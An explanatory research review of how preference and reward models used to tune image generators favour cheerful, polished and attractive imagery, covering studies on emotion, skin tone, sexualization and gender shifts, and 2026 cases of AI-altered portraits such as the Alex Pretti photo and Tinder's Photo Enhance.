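Editing could have left small defects that lowered the scores of the negative pictures, which were all edits of happy ones, but this can't be the whole explanation, because HPSv2 chose correctly 88% of the time for sadness and 70% for anger on the same kind of pictures. ImageReward was close to guessing on anger and fear (55% and 49%) and better on sadness (77%). The bias against negative emotion is therefore strong in HPSv3 and much weaker in some older scoring models.

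The researchers then tested generators on 120 prompts, which they made by writing 30 emotionally neutral prompts with a gap for one word and filling the gap with happy, sad, angry or fearful terms. Software cropped each picture to the face, and BLIP scored how well the face showed the requested emotion.

| Generator | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
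| DanceFlux | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| PrefFlux | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Nano Banana | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The comparison between FLUX.1 [dev] and DanceFlux is the best evidence on mood, because DanceFlux is a tuned copy of FLUX.1 [dev] and both started from the same random noise. Tuning nearly halved the score for anger, lowered the scores for fear and sadness, and raised the score for happiness. When the prompt named a negative emotion, DanceFlux usually drew neutral or even cheerful faces. PrefFlux, another tuned copy, showed no such loss, so the effect on mood also depends on the reward.

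These are averages over 30 prompts, and BLIP is less reliable on fear than on anger or sadness, so the small differences don't mean much. The prompts were also easy to override because only one word expressed the emotion and the rest was neutral. DanceFlux might do better with a prompt about a mother crying at a graveside, which contains several cues. Guo and colleagues also note that Mehta and Buntain found in 2024 that generators leaned toward negative emotions. Since a cheerful bias is therefore not a fixed property of image generators, the change from FLUX.1 [dev] to DanceFlux is more informative than any one model's scores.

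### Photographs and paintings

A blurry generated picture may just be a bad picture, so Guo and colleagues also used real photographs whose makers probably meant them to look rough. They used a language model to direct a search of the contest photographs in AVA for traits such as motion blur, grain and extreme exposure, which found about 6,270 photographs. A second model discarded those that didn't look deliberate and wrote two captions for each of the remaining 2,928, one that described the style and one that left it out.

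In *merged aa recaptioned*, a related set of captions, the full and clean versions can be very different. One full caption describes a poster "streaked by a strong radial blur", with its text smeared beyond reading, while the clean caption is just "a poster". The generator Z-Image Turbo made a new picture from each clean caption, and HPSv3 scored both the original photograph and the new picture against the full caption. The photograph should easily score higher, because the generator never received the description of the style.

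The photographs scored 5.90 points lower on average. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and for extreme exposure, and 13.2 for a category called analog degradation. Typical HPSv3 scores run from about 0 to 15, so these differences are very large.

Guo and colleagues argue that the test is fair because HPSv3's training data included real photographs. But Ma and colleagues describe those photographs as "high-quality" and kept only the top tenth by aesthetic score. HPSv3 was probably trained on few deliberately blurred photographs, and on none that its makers presented as good. Its low scores may reflect unfamiliarity with blur as well as a learned penalty for it. Training a generator on HPSv3 would discourage blur just as much either way, but the scores are weaker evidence of what HPSv3's raters thought of such pictures.

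The evidence from paintings is less useful. About 10,000 works from LAPIS, a dataset of art ratings, averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would put them tenth of 12 on its August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. This isn't a direct comparison, because the generators worked from different prompts. Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73 even though the prompt specified Fauvism, the movement it helped to start. To rule out confusion about what the paintings showed, the researchers checked that BLIP could match them to their captions. The average matching score was 0.996, against 0.086 when they shuffled the captions. That shows the captions were accurate and BLIP could recognize the paintings, but HPSv3 is a different model and might still have misread some of them.

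### Anti-war pictures and other social criticism

The conference poster by Guo and colleagues adds prompts with a political or social message. One describes a kneeling soldier under a blood-red sky, and another describes a choking river and a child in a mask. Others deal with censorship, digital overload and unequal schools. The researchers gave the same prompts to DanceFlux and FLUX.1 Krea. They report that for every prompt, the criticism was lost in DanceFlux's polished image but remained in Krea's.

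These examples are the most relevant to the worry about sanitized reality, because the harshness is part of the message, but they are also the project's weakest evidence. The poster mentions a set of 100 pairs but gives no figures from human raters on how much of the criticism remained. Comparing with Krea also brings back the problem of different starting models, which using FLUX.1 [dev] would have avoided.

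In the poster's main result, HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher in all 20 pairs. But HPSv3 also gives DanceFlux higher average scores than Krea on ordinary captions about buses and kitchens (13.9 against 12.1), so much of that result could come from DanceFlux's general polish and be unrelated to war or pollution.

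## Are faces rewarded for beauty or for image fidelity?

Beauty and image fidelity can both raise a face's score, and the balance varies between reward models. Most of the preference models tested give higher scores to more attractive faces, and optimizing images for one of those scores made faces prettier even when the prompt asked for an unattractive one. Some reward models also show a fidelity preference, meaning they score an image highly because it looks like an unaltered photograph, whoever it shows. Most of the evidence on beauty comes from Mannering and colleagues, who tested human raters, then models trained on such raters' judgments, and then images optimized for a model's score.

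### How people rank real faces

A rater who picks the prettier of two generated faces may be picking the better-made picture, because badly drawn eyes or teeth reduce both beauty and image quality. Mannering and colleagues addressed this problem by including photographs. They told 47 online participants that all the images were AI-generated, but half were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference", then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face looked on scales from 0 to 100.

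The main test excluded the generated faces and compared the two photographs in each set. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the person they found more attractive, whether the instructions mentioned fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The difference in attractiveness between the higher- and lower-ranked photographs was larger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference can therefore reduce the bias toward attractive faces, but it doesn't eliminate it.

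These p-values are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't measure its size. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had already put first. The more attractive celebrities might also have had better photographers, although none of the photographs carried a "blurry" label.

People may not separate beauty from fidelity. Mannering and colleagues cite an experiment by Makowski and colleagues, who briefly showed people real faces and asked which ones were AI-generated. More attractive faces seemed more real to them.

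### The simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues used the same rankings to simulate a leaderboard with two teams, photographs and generated faces. From each set, they picked the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face, so the photographs had an average attractiveness rating of 34.1 and the generated faces 67.9. Both teams started at 1500 Elo points, and the researchers replayed the participants' choices in random order 10,000 times. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on average, which corresponds to winning 67% of contests on the usual Elo scale.

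The researchers then reversed the selection, comparing the more attractive photographs (63.5) with the less attractive generated faces (53.7). The photographs led by only 12 points. Among participants who had ranked by fidelity, the generated faces were still 3 points ahead.

The two cases aren't mirror images, because the gap in attractiveness was 33.8 points in one and 9.8 in the other. A rough calculation can allow for this. Suppose each point of attractiveness is worth *a* Elo points and the generated faces have a fixed advantage of *g*. Then

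33.8a + g = 124

−9.8a + g = −12

which gives a ≈ 3.1 and g ≈ 19. If the faces had been equally attractive, the generated team would have led by about 19 points. For participants who ranked by fidelity, the same calculation gives an advantage of 29 points. Mannering and colleagues assume that photographs have higher fidelity than generated faces, but these participants apparently didn't see it that way. The simulation is therefore good evidence that attractiveness can decide contests between pictures of similar quality, and weaker evidence that it outweighs visible flaws.

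Mannering and colleagues present the result as a possible weakness of leaderboards, but they don't claim to measure the distortion in any real one. Most prompts on a public leaderboard presumably don't ask for a face. If a tenth of contests involved faces, and a model won 67% of those and half of the rest, it would gain about 12 Elo points overall, a small advantage but enough to separate models that would otherwise be tied.

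### Editing one feature at a time

Mannering and colleagues tested the scores themselves using edited versions of 100 CelebA-HQ portraits. They used software that adjusts one labelled attribute at a time, such as hair colour, makeup or "attractive". For each of 40 attributes, they made four versions of each portrait, strengthening or weakening the attribute by a random amount. Seven scoring models then scored the 16,000 images against the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows how closely each score followed the strength of the edits.

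| Scoring model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | Not in its top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | Not in its top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

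"Attractive" was the attribute most strongly correlated with the scores of every preference model except ImageReward, whose raters' instructions emphasized beauty the least. ImageReward's correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each image. More detailed captions usually weakened the correlation for the other preference models too, but didn't remove it.

Mannering and colleagues conclude that the attractiveness bias appears only after training on human preferences, and they call the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor a non-preference control. That label is misleading because the predictor was also trained on human ratings, as Taylor and colleagues document, although people rated single images instead of choosing between them.

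The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. The fifth-strongest attribute for the predictor had a correlation of −0.31, so the correlation between its scores and "attractive" could be almost as high as ImageReward's 0.30 and still miss the top five. Its strongest attributes were blond hair, a pointy nose, earrings and arched eyebrows, which suggests that it gives higher scores to a certain kind of glamorous woman. CLIP is a better control because it was not trained on human preferences, and its scores fell with makeup and lipstick.

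The editing software might change more than the intended attribute. For example, it may draw attractive faces more cleanly because its training data contained more of them. Mannering and colleagues therefore also scored unedited photographs, concentrating on HPSv3 because the other preference models were trained only on generated images. HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in CelebA-HQ and also in SCUT-FBP5500, a dataset of faces with beauty ratings. Among the 40 CelebA-HQ attributes, "attractive" was the best predictor of the score.

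In 50,000 pictures from five generators, predicted attractiveness had correlations of 0.07 to 0.35 with four preference scores, and the correlations were generally lowest for FLUX.2. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores, so attractiveness is one influence among many on the score of an ordinary picture. Mannering and colleagues also propose a correction that removes most of that influence. But as the golden-light calculation showed, tuning can turn a mild preference into a near-universal style.

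### Optimizing a picture of an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues used noise optimization to test directly whether a score pushes faces toward beauty. They gave three fast generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and, for 5,000 images per generator, ran 20 steps to raise the image's HPSv2.1 score for that prompt. A separate network predicted attractiveness from 0 to 1.

During optimization, the average predicted attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward pictures for matching their prompts, but the score rose as the pictures matched them less well. With SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. SDXL-Turbo's faces were already much more attractive than PixArt-α's before optimization, so the optimization did not cause all of SDXL-Turbo's failure to follow the prompt.

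A smaller test used 100 PixArt-α images for each of three prompts, which asked for an unattractive face, an attractive face or just a face. All three groups became more attractive. Among the 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces whose apparent age changed looked younger.

The attractiveness predictor was trained on labels of real photographs and agreed with CelebA's labels only 81% of the time. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested three other automatic measures, two of them built on the same datasets. Those measures correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.48 to 0.61), but they clearly distinguished between faces generated from prompts for attractive people and those from prompts for unattractive people. A rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is therefore very unlikely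 to be a measurement error, although a rise of a few hundredths could be.

The experiment shows that raising the HPSv2.1 score makes these faces more attractive, but not which change the score responds to, since youth, smooth skin and cleaner rendering could all increase together. Mannering and colleagues also didn't optimize an unrelated score for comparison, which would have shown how much attractiveness rises when the noise changes for another reason.

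They used two small runs to check whether training has the same effect. One tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1, and the other tuned a simple face generator on PickScore. In both, predicted attractiveness rose over three rounds of training, and the faces became younger and more often female. Visible flaws also became less common, so some of the increase in predicted attractiveness may have come from repairing bad faces. Current generators draw fewer bad faces to begin with, and neither run can show how much their faces would change.

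### Sexualization, race and gender

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested how noise optimization affects the bodies and apparent identity of people in generated images. Their prompts for the body test named a gender and, in many cases, an ethnic group and an everyday activity, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. Software checked the pictures for sexual content before and after optimization.

PickScore had the largest effect. Optimizing for it raised the share of pictures classed as not safe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. These figures include mildly suggestive pictures as well as nudity, because the researchers counted every picture the classifier rated above "neutral", including those rated "low". The share of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some of the researchers' examples, subjects lose their clothes during optimization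 even though the prompts described ordinary scenes.

In the race and gender test, the researchers searched for starting noise that made the generator draw, for example, a Black female doctor when the prompt mentioned only a doctor. They then optimized that noise for each score. Software classified each face by comparing it with portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender.

Some faces would change category under any optimization, so the researchers needed a baseline. They built a score called Incompression, which depends only on the amount of fine detail in small blocks of the image and uses no training data. The paper and its supplement are inconsistent about whether this score rewards more detail or less, but either way it contains no information about people.

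| Score raised | Black faces classed as White afterwards | Asian faces classed as White afterwards | White faces still classed as White |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 93.2% | 99.1% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 96.7% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 86.6% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 78.4% |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 5.7% | 15.6% | 63.6% |
| Incompression (baseline) | 10.4% | 15.0% | 90.3% |

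Optimizing for HPS or ImageReward turned most Black and Asian faces White, far more than the baseline did. Optimizing for PickScore changed no more Black faces than the baseline, but about twice as many Asian ones. Lowering HPS instead of raising it turned 16.2% of White faces Black, compared with 0.2% when HPS was raised, which supports the idea that the direction of these changes comes from the score.

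A general preference for attractive faces can't explain this pattern. ImageReward had the weakest attractiveness bias of the preference models in the editing test but one of the strongest shifts toward White faces. PickScore had a strong attractiveness bias and the largest effect on sexualization, but changed few Black faces. Removing one of these biases could therefore leave the others in place.

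Gender shifts also depend on the score. Optimizing for ImageReward turned more than 39% of female faces male, and optimizing for CLIP turned more than 26% male. In Mannering and colleagues' experiment, optimizing for HPSv2.1 mostly turned male faces female. The prompts also differed, with Abdel Magid and colleagues using occupations and Mannering and colleagues asking only for a face.

In a separate test on matched pictures, Abdel Magid and colleagues found that scores tended to be higher when the person's gender was the more common one in the pictured occupation in the United States. A score can therefore push a picture of a pilot or a nurse toward the more common gender in that job, whether or not that makes the person more attractive. HPS and ImageReward also ranked pictures of White people highest even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest", so this ranking didn't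 depend on a flattering description.

Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't train a generator on the scores, but Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. They tuned a video generator separately on HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, then compared each version with the untuned original, using prompts about people doing 42 activities, such as baking or cycling. The gender balance of the videos shifted toward the gender that each score favored. Portrayals also became more consistent from frame to frame, so a stereotyped portrayal was more likely to last through the whole video. The experiment didn't measure attractiveness, but it shows that training can pass a score's biases about people on to a generator.

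### Changing the skin in a photograph

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, argues that some apparent biases of this kind are really a dislike of altered pictures. Xu took 210 photographs of real faces and made the skin lighter or darker in small steps, leaving the rest of each photograph alone. Four scorers rated every version with the neutral prompt "a photo". For each version, Xu calculated

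change = score of the altered photograph − score of the original

A scorer that favors light skin should raise an image's score when the skin is lightened and lower it when the skin is darkened. A scorer that favors fidelity should lower the score in both cases, so the original image should score highest.

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and PickScore both produced the upside-down U. The predictor still scored lighter skin slightly higher than darker skin, while PickScore showed no reliable difference between the two. ImageReward's penalty was too weak to distinguish from zero. HPSv2's scores hardly changed when skin was altered, and on average were very slightly higher for the altered versions.

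To check whether the penalty depended on skin, Xu ran what the paper calls placebo tests. The most useful one applied the same lightness change to everything except the skin. The penalty was about the same size, at 0.81 times the original for the LAION predictor and 1.22 times for PickScore, and neither ratio differed significantly from 1. These two scorers seem to penalize an unnatural change in lightness wherever it occurs.

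Other placebo tests suggest that "fidelity preference" is too broad a name. The LAION predictor penalized every kind of change, but it penalized blur about six times as heavily as a change in skin. PickScore penalized shifts in hue but gave higher scores to strongly blurred faces, which a scorer that favored faithful photographs in general wouldn't do. PickScore's higher scores for blur fit better with Krea's complaint about waxy skin, since blurring a portrait removes pores and wrinkles.

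HPSv2 may also give softened faces higher scores. Xu treats the changes in its scores as negligible because they are numerically tiny, but HPSv2 also uses a much smaller scale than the LAION predictor. Blur raised HPSv2 scores by about 0.013. In the noise-optimization experiment by Mannering and colleagues, HPSv2.1 scores for a single prompt typically varied by 0.01 to 0.02, so the effect of blur could easily change how similar pictures rank. The effect of skin lightness, at 0.0008, is small even on that scale.

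### Generated faces as misleading evidence

Xu repeated the skin test on 54 pictures of people made by the generator SDXL. This time, the LAION predictor scored darker skin higher at every step. Choosing the highest-scoring of four versions shifted skin tone by 26 degrees on a standard scale, roughly one step on the six-step scale that dermatologists use. On real photographs, the shift was 0.2 degrees and not significant.

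HPSv2 favored darker skin on generated faces but lighter skin on real ones, while PickScore's preference for darker skin was only weaker on real faces. A researcher who tested only generated faces could therefore misjudge both the size and the direction of a bias.

Xu attributes the result to the way SDXL renders different skin tones. That explanation is incomplete. The test compares each altered face with its own original, so differences between SDXL's pictures should mostly cancel out. SDXL may have made the faces too bright, in which case darkening would improve them.

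Xu also tried to test how body shape affects scores by stretching and narrowing people's torsos in generated pictures. For three of the scorers, scores clearly fell with both changes. The scores closely followed how much the software had distorted the picture and had almost no relation to the body's measured width. So the test can't show whether these scorers favor slim people, which matters because slimmer bodies are part of glamorization.

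### Why both findings can hold

Xu changed skin lightness, while Mannering and colleagues changed attractiveness. A scorer can penalize an oddly lit face and still score the prettier of two natural-looking faces higher. Xu similarly holds that the skin test neither confirms nor refutes the race results from Abdel Magid and colleagues, because a small change in lightness doesn't change a person's features or hair.

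A preference for fidelity also can't easily explain the correlations in the editing experiment. Mannering and colleagues strengthened and weakened each attribute about equally often. If the scorers had penalized every edit according to its size, an edit toward beauty would have lowered the score as much as an equal edit away from it. The correlation would then have been about zero, but PickScore's was 0.64. For fidelity to explain this, the software would have had to damage unattractive faces much more than attractive ones.

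Xu's warning about generated faces is harder to dismiss. The highest correlations with attractiveness came from edited images, and HPSv3's correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.35 on unedited photographs. Editing may therefore explain part of the 0.52, although other differences between photographs could also weaken the correlation. Mannering and colleagues focused their photograph tests on HPSv3, which Xu didn't test. The evidence of an attractiveness bias in PickScore and HPSv2.1 rests on edited and generated faces.

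Glamorization during tuning depends on how the reward scores generated faces. If PickScore favors attractive generated faces, a generator trained on it will tend to make them, even if PickScore treats photographs differently. Results on photographs matter more for filtering training data and for understanding what the raters originally preferred. The attractiveness bias is therefore well supported as an explanation of what reward tuning does to faces, but less certain as a general description of the scores.

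### How attractive generated faces already are

Several surveys have examined faces made by finished generators. Alvero and colleagues gave 27 generators prompts that named an occupation, a sex and an ethnic or national group but never mentioned beauty. They had 550 Americans rate a sample of generated faces and photographs from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, the faces averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

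Faces generated by Playground v2.5, whose developers aimed for aesthetic quality, scored above the average professional fashion model on both of the main automatic measures. The difference between White and Black faces on those measures was also larger in generated pictures than in photographs (0.61 standard deviations compared with 0.23 on one measure).

This is strong evidence that generators beautify people without being prompted to, but it doesn't identify the cause. Alvero and colleagues point out that new versions of a generator differ in training data, filtering, architecture and preference tuning at once. The same problem affects *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), which compared 13,200 faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the same number from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and found narrower beauty norms in the newer model.

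*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* documents other beauty norms. Its raters judged that 86.5% of the pictures showed people with lighter skin and 74% showed people aged 18 to 34. They put 22% in the upper half of a scale for sexualized content. Some requests for unflattering features also failed. For example, a prompt for a man with deep wrinkles produced men without any. But prompts with negative traits, such as frizzy hair or a wide nose, tended to produce more sexualized pictures, so sexualization doesn't always accompany conventional beauty.

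That study didn't compare generators before and after reward training. But one of its two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, had no preference training according to Mannering and colleagues, and the raters' answers didn't differ significantly between the two. The young, light-skinned people in at least half of these pictures therefore probably came from the training images or the filters applied to them.

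## Are real people and events distorted?

A picture distorts a real subject if it makes a named person or documented event look more beautiful, heroic or dramatic than the record supports, and someone presents it as accurate or viewers believe it is. This happened publicly in 2026, and in tests, photo-editing tools often changed faces in ways nobody requested. But no study seems to have isolated the reward's effect by comparing pictures of named people or documented events from before and after reward tuning.

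This definition depends partly on what viewers believe. UK Election Analysis' *AI-generated images* describes pictures from the 2024 British campaign that showed the politician Nigel Farage in a Union Jack suit, riding a lion. The pictures make him look heroic, but hardly anyone would mistake them for a record of a real event. A portrait that slightly improves someone's looks is much more likely to mislead viewers.

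### Photo editors that change the face

Distortion is easiest to see in photo editing, because the result can be compared with the original picture. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026) tested five current commercial editing models as tools for previewing cosmetic surgery. The main failure was "generic beautification", meaning smoother skin, brighter teeth and slightly larger eyes. The requests ruled out beauty filters, airbrushing and wrinkle removal, but in the paper's example, GPT Image 2.6 still smoothed the forehead when the request concerned only the jaw and neck.

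Ilyosbekov measured the average colour difference between each original and its edited version. The median was 6.6 in the area the model was supposed to change and 3.1 in a part of the upper face it was supposed to leave alone. FLUX 3 was an exception. It kept nose edits almost entirely in the right place and barely changed anything when asked for a facelift, so a current editor can leave the rest of a face alone. Pasting only the requested area of the edited image onto the original photograph also cut the median change elsewhere to 0.04.

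These figures include any change in colour, whether or not it flatters the person. The test used only 15 faces, all synthetic, and a request for a facelift already implies that the person should look better. But even mild flattery can do harm here, because a patient may expect a result that no operation can deliver.

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three open image editors 84 photographs of real people, balanced by race, gender and age, and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions asked for a change in race, skin tone or gender. Two AI models judged that the editors had lightened the skin in 62–71% of the 5,040 results. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people.

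Human raters saw much less lightening than the AI judges did. On a sample of 500 pictures, scored on a scale where 3 meant no change, the three editors averaged 3.46 to 3.64 from the AI judges and 3.18 to 3.22 from people. The human raters also found significant differences between racial groups, so the evidence that lightening is uneven is stronger than the evidence for its overall rate. Some of the lightening may come from brighter scenes, and a pale face has less room to become lighter. When Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's features to one editor's instructions, unrequested changes in apparent race fell sharply for Black and Indian people. The editor could therefore preserve people's appearance better than it did by default.

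Neither study compared an editor before and after reward training, and the editors' training data is another possible explanation. *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026) describes a large set of training examples for editors, including a task called "Human Beautification" with instructions to smooth skin and brighten eyes. *Unlocking the Potential of Image Editing via Concept Scaling and Dense Supervision* (2026) lists skin whitening, a smaller face and a slimmer nose among its editing tasks. Even without a reward model, an editor trained on such examples could learn to beautify people on request and then do it when asked only for a clearer picture.

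*Diffusion-based Facial Aesthetics Enhancement with 3D Structure Guidance* (2025) tested a tool built to beautify faces and found that older people lost more of their resemblance to themselves than younger people did. Such tools remove wrinkles and sagging skin, which help to identify a person.

### Generated politicians and wars

Image generators prompted with a person's name often fail to draw the right person. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* tested three generators with neutral prompts, such as "X gives a speech to a crowd", using the names of the main democratic parties' German candidates for the 2024 European election. It reports that the pictures could rarely pass for the actual candidate.

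Safety rules can also change a politician's appearance. GDELT Project's *How DALL-E's Guardrails Made the Obamas White* reports that OpenAI's DALL-E drew other people in place of several American politicians instead of refusing the request. Donald Trump became a vigorous middle-aged man, Joe Biden a tired older one, and the Obamas became white. Researchers who rated the Trump picture for vigor could easily attribute the result to a preference for heroic subjects, when the cause was a rule against depicting real people.

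When a political image flatters someone, its maker often intended it to. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) found candidates and their supporters using undisclosed AI images to build a positive public image, in one case by showing a politician as a soldier in battle. It also found images that aged politicians to make them look unfit for office. In UZH News' *False Heroes*, the researcher Roland Meyer compares image generators to "wish fulfillment machines". If the same tools produce flattering and unflattering images on request, heroic pictures of politicians are weak evidence that the tools glamorize people by default.

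Pictures of war are closer to the worry about sanitized reality. Early in the Israel–Hamas war, people shared AI images of Gaza in which survivors smiled among the ruins. L'Orient Today's *When internet users use AI to make the Hamas-Israel war more aesthetic* contrasts these polished scenes, which had no blood or tears, with the real photographs available at the time. One viewer had called such a picture "the photo of the century". Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Absorbing Images* discusses another, of three smiling, dust-covered children holding small Palestinian flags. A journalist had posted it with a message of hope, but the essay's author noticed its "staged, quasi-cinematic quality" and soon suspected that it wasn't real. Both pictures fit the idea that image generators make cheerful, cinematic scenes by default, but their makers may have asked for hopeful images.

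Systematic studies of news subjects haven't settled whether reward tuning also prettifies disasters, poverty and historical scenes. In *Visualizing conflict*, Theodosiou, Papa and Markou examined 28 AI images of the same war. *Pixels of Prejudice* analyzed 1,200 pictures that DALL-E 3 made from 300 prompts on seven news topics, and tested whether rewording the prompts reduced bias. Both papers studied finished generators, so neither can isolate the effect of the reward.

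### Three cases from 2026

In January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse. News outlets then used an AI-enhanced version of his official staff portrait. The enhanced portrait gave him broader shoulders, tanned skin and a less prominent nose, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). The cable channel MS NOW told Snopes that it didn't know the picture had been altered. The available original was a photograph of a photograph, so whoever enhanced it probably just wanted a clearer copy.

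PetaPixel attributes the flattering result to AI models' tendency to make people better-looking. That is plausible, but a model that sharpens a poor image has to invent detail, and what it invents may flatter someone by chance. Somebody also used AI to alter a blurry video frame of the shooting. Lead Stories' *Flawed AI-Enhanced Image of ICE Encounter With Alex Pretti* (2026) found that a kneeling agent was missing his head and hands. Pretti had been holding a phone, but *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) reports that the altered frame seemed to show a handgun. That error was far more serious than a smaller nose, and it did not glamorize Pretti. Channels TV reports that an enhanced frame reached the floor of the US Senate.

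Also in 2026, the dating app Tinder introduced Photo Enhance, which automatically edited some users' profile pictures. According to Tinder's *Photo Enhance* page, the tool makes photos clearer and better lit, is not designed to change facial features or skin tone, and checks whether the result still looks like the user. *When AI Tries to Improve Us* reports complaints that the tool had added teeth to closed-mouth smiles, lightened skin and removed freckles. One user, Jeni Rubin, said "Those are not my teeth" in an interview quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues*.

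Tinder paused the tool in 13 US states. It also said more than 90% of users who received an enhanced picture had kept it, and fewer than 0.5% had flagged it as inaccurate. These figures are some evidence that most of the edits were harmless or welcome, but the first also counts people who never looked closely, because the edit was the default. Rubin found her edited picture only after a month away from the app.

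The third case involves invented people in a real war. *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) describes patriotic AI videos that content farms posted during the US war with Iran. In one, a soldier at a hilltop post asks viewers to remember that he was "someone's son". The account, "America's Honor", began posting in July 2026 and had more than 113,000 followers by October. The soldier doesn't exist, so the video flatters no particular person, but it can still give viewers a false picture of the war.

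Four causes could have contributed in each case, and the public record doesn't separate them.

| Case | What the maker asked for | What the platform favors | What the generator may have added by default | The reward behind that default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretti's portrait | Probably a clearer picture, possibly a more handsome man | Sharp, sympathetic portraits may spread more easily | Broader shoulders, a tan, a smaller nose | Unknown, because the generator is unknown |
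| Tinder's edits | Users asked for nothing; Tinder wanted clearer, better-lit photos | A dating app may benefit from attractive profiles | Teeth, lighter skin, no freckles | Unknown; Tinder's page doesn't name a model |
| Soldier videos | A patriotic character with an emotional script | Videos that win views and followers | Good looks or cinematic light | Unknown |

Tinder's case is the best evidence of an unwanted default, because the users made no request and the company says it didn't want facial changes. But the model might have added teeth because smiling photographs are common in its training data. The soldier videos are the weakest evidence, because the script would make the soldiers seem heroic even with plain lighting.

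The reward could plausibly contribute, since HPSv3 gives low scores to deliberately rough photographs and DanceFlux produced polished images for anti-war prompts. But the person making an image can easily override any cheerful default. PetaPixel also reports that the White House published a photograph of the protester Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest that had been altered to show her crying, when her expression had been stoic.

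### When every object is right

The two Pretti portraits show how a picture can mislead even if it contains all the right elements. Both show a bearded man with glasses, in scrubs, in front of an American flag. A reward that only checks for the requested objects would probably score them about the same. But people look at a portrait to learn what someone looked like, and the altered version gets his appearance wrong.

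Styling can also distort real events. Suppose a picture of a real flood shows the correct street, the correct depth of water and the right number of people on the roofs, but adds golden light and calm faces. Viewers may conclude that the weather had cleared and that nobody was very frightened. If it was raining and people were terrified, the picture is wrong on both points. This argument is weaker for styling that conveys little information, such as slightly stronger contrast.

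Glamour can also affect who gets sympathy. TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Mocks AI-Altered Alex Pretti Image Accidentally Aired by MS NOW* reports that Rogan, a podcaster, accused the channel of making Pretti handsome so that people would care more about his death, and asked, "are ugly people less valuable?" The channel said it hadn't made the edit. The question is still a good one, because an image generator that flatters people by default makes it easier to sympathize with a face the victim didn't have.

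One could reply that photographers have always done this. In 1863, Alexander Gardner and his colleagues moved a dead soldier's body at Gettysburg to make a better picture. Portrait photographers arrange the lights and ask for a smile, and picture editors choose one frame from hundreds. Pretti's original portrait was posed in front of a flag. On this view, there was never an untouched record, and AI only makes an old practice easier.

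The reply holds for advertisements, labelled illustrations and portraits that people order of themselves, where viewers expect some flattery and the subject can reject the result. It also corrects critics of glamour who mistake plainness for truth. A grey picture of a flood that happened at sunset would be wrong too. A picture should show what the record supports, however beautiful that is.

The comparison with photography fails when styling replaces evidence. A photographer who waits for golden light records light that was there, and a picture editor who chooses the one smiling frame chooses a smile that occurred. A generator can add either when neither existed. Heavy staging can also do this, but Gardner's picture misled people, so it is a poor defence of doing the same again. In SBS's *These viral images of the Hamas-Israel war aren't real. Does it matter?*, the photojournalist Andrew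 Quilty compares AI images of war to hiring "a Disney cartoonist" to depict it.

Responsibility also differs, because Gardner knew what he had moved and a newspaper could in principle have asked him. Someone who asks an image editor to sharpen a portrait may not know that it has also changed the nose, so nobody can warn the next person who uses the picture. Photographers also have different tastes, while a popular generator may apply the same taste to millions of pictures. If most of its pictures of floods have golden light, someone who learns about floods from them may conclude that floods usually look that way.

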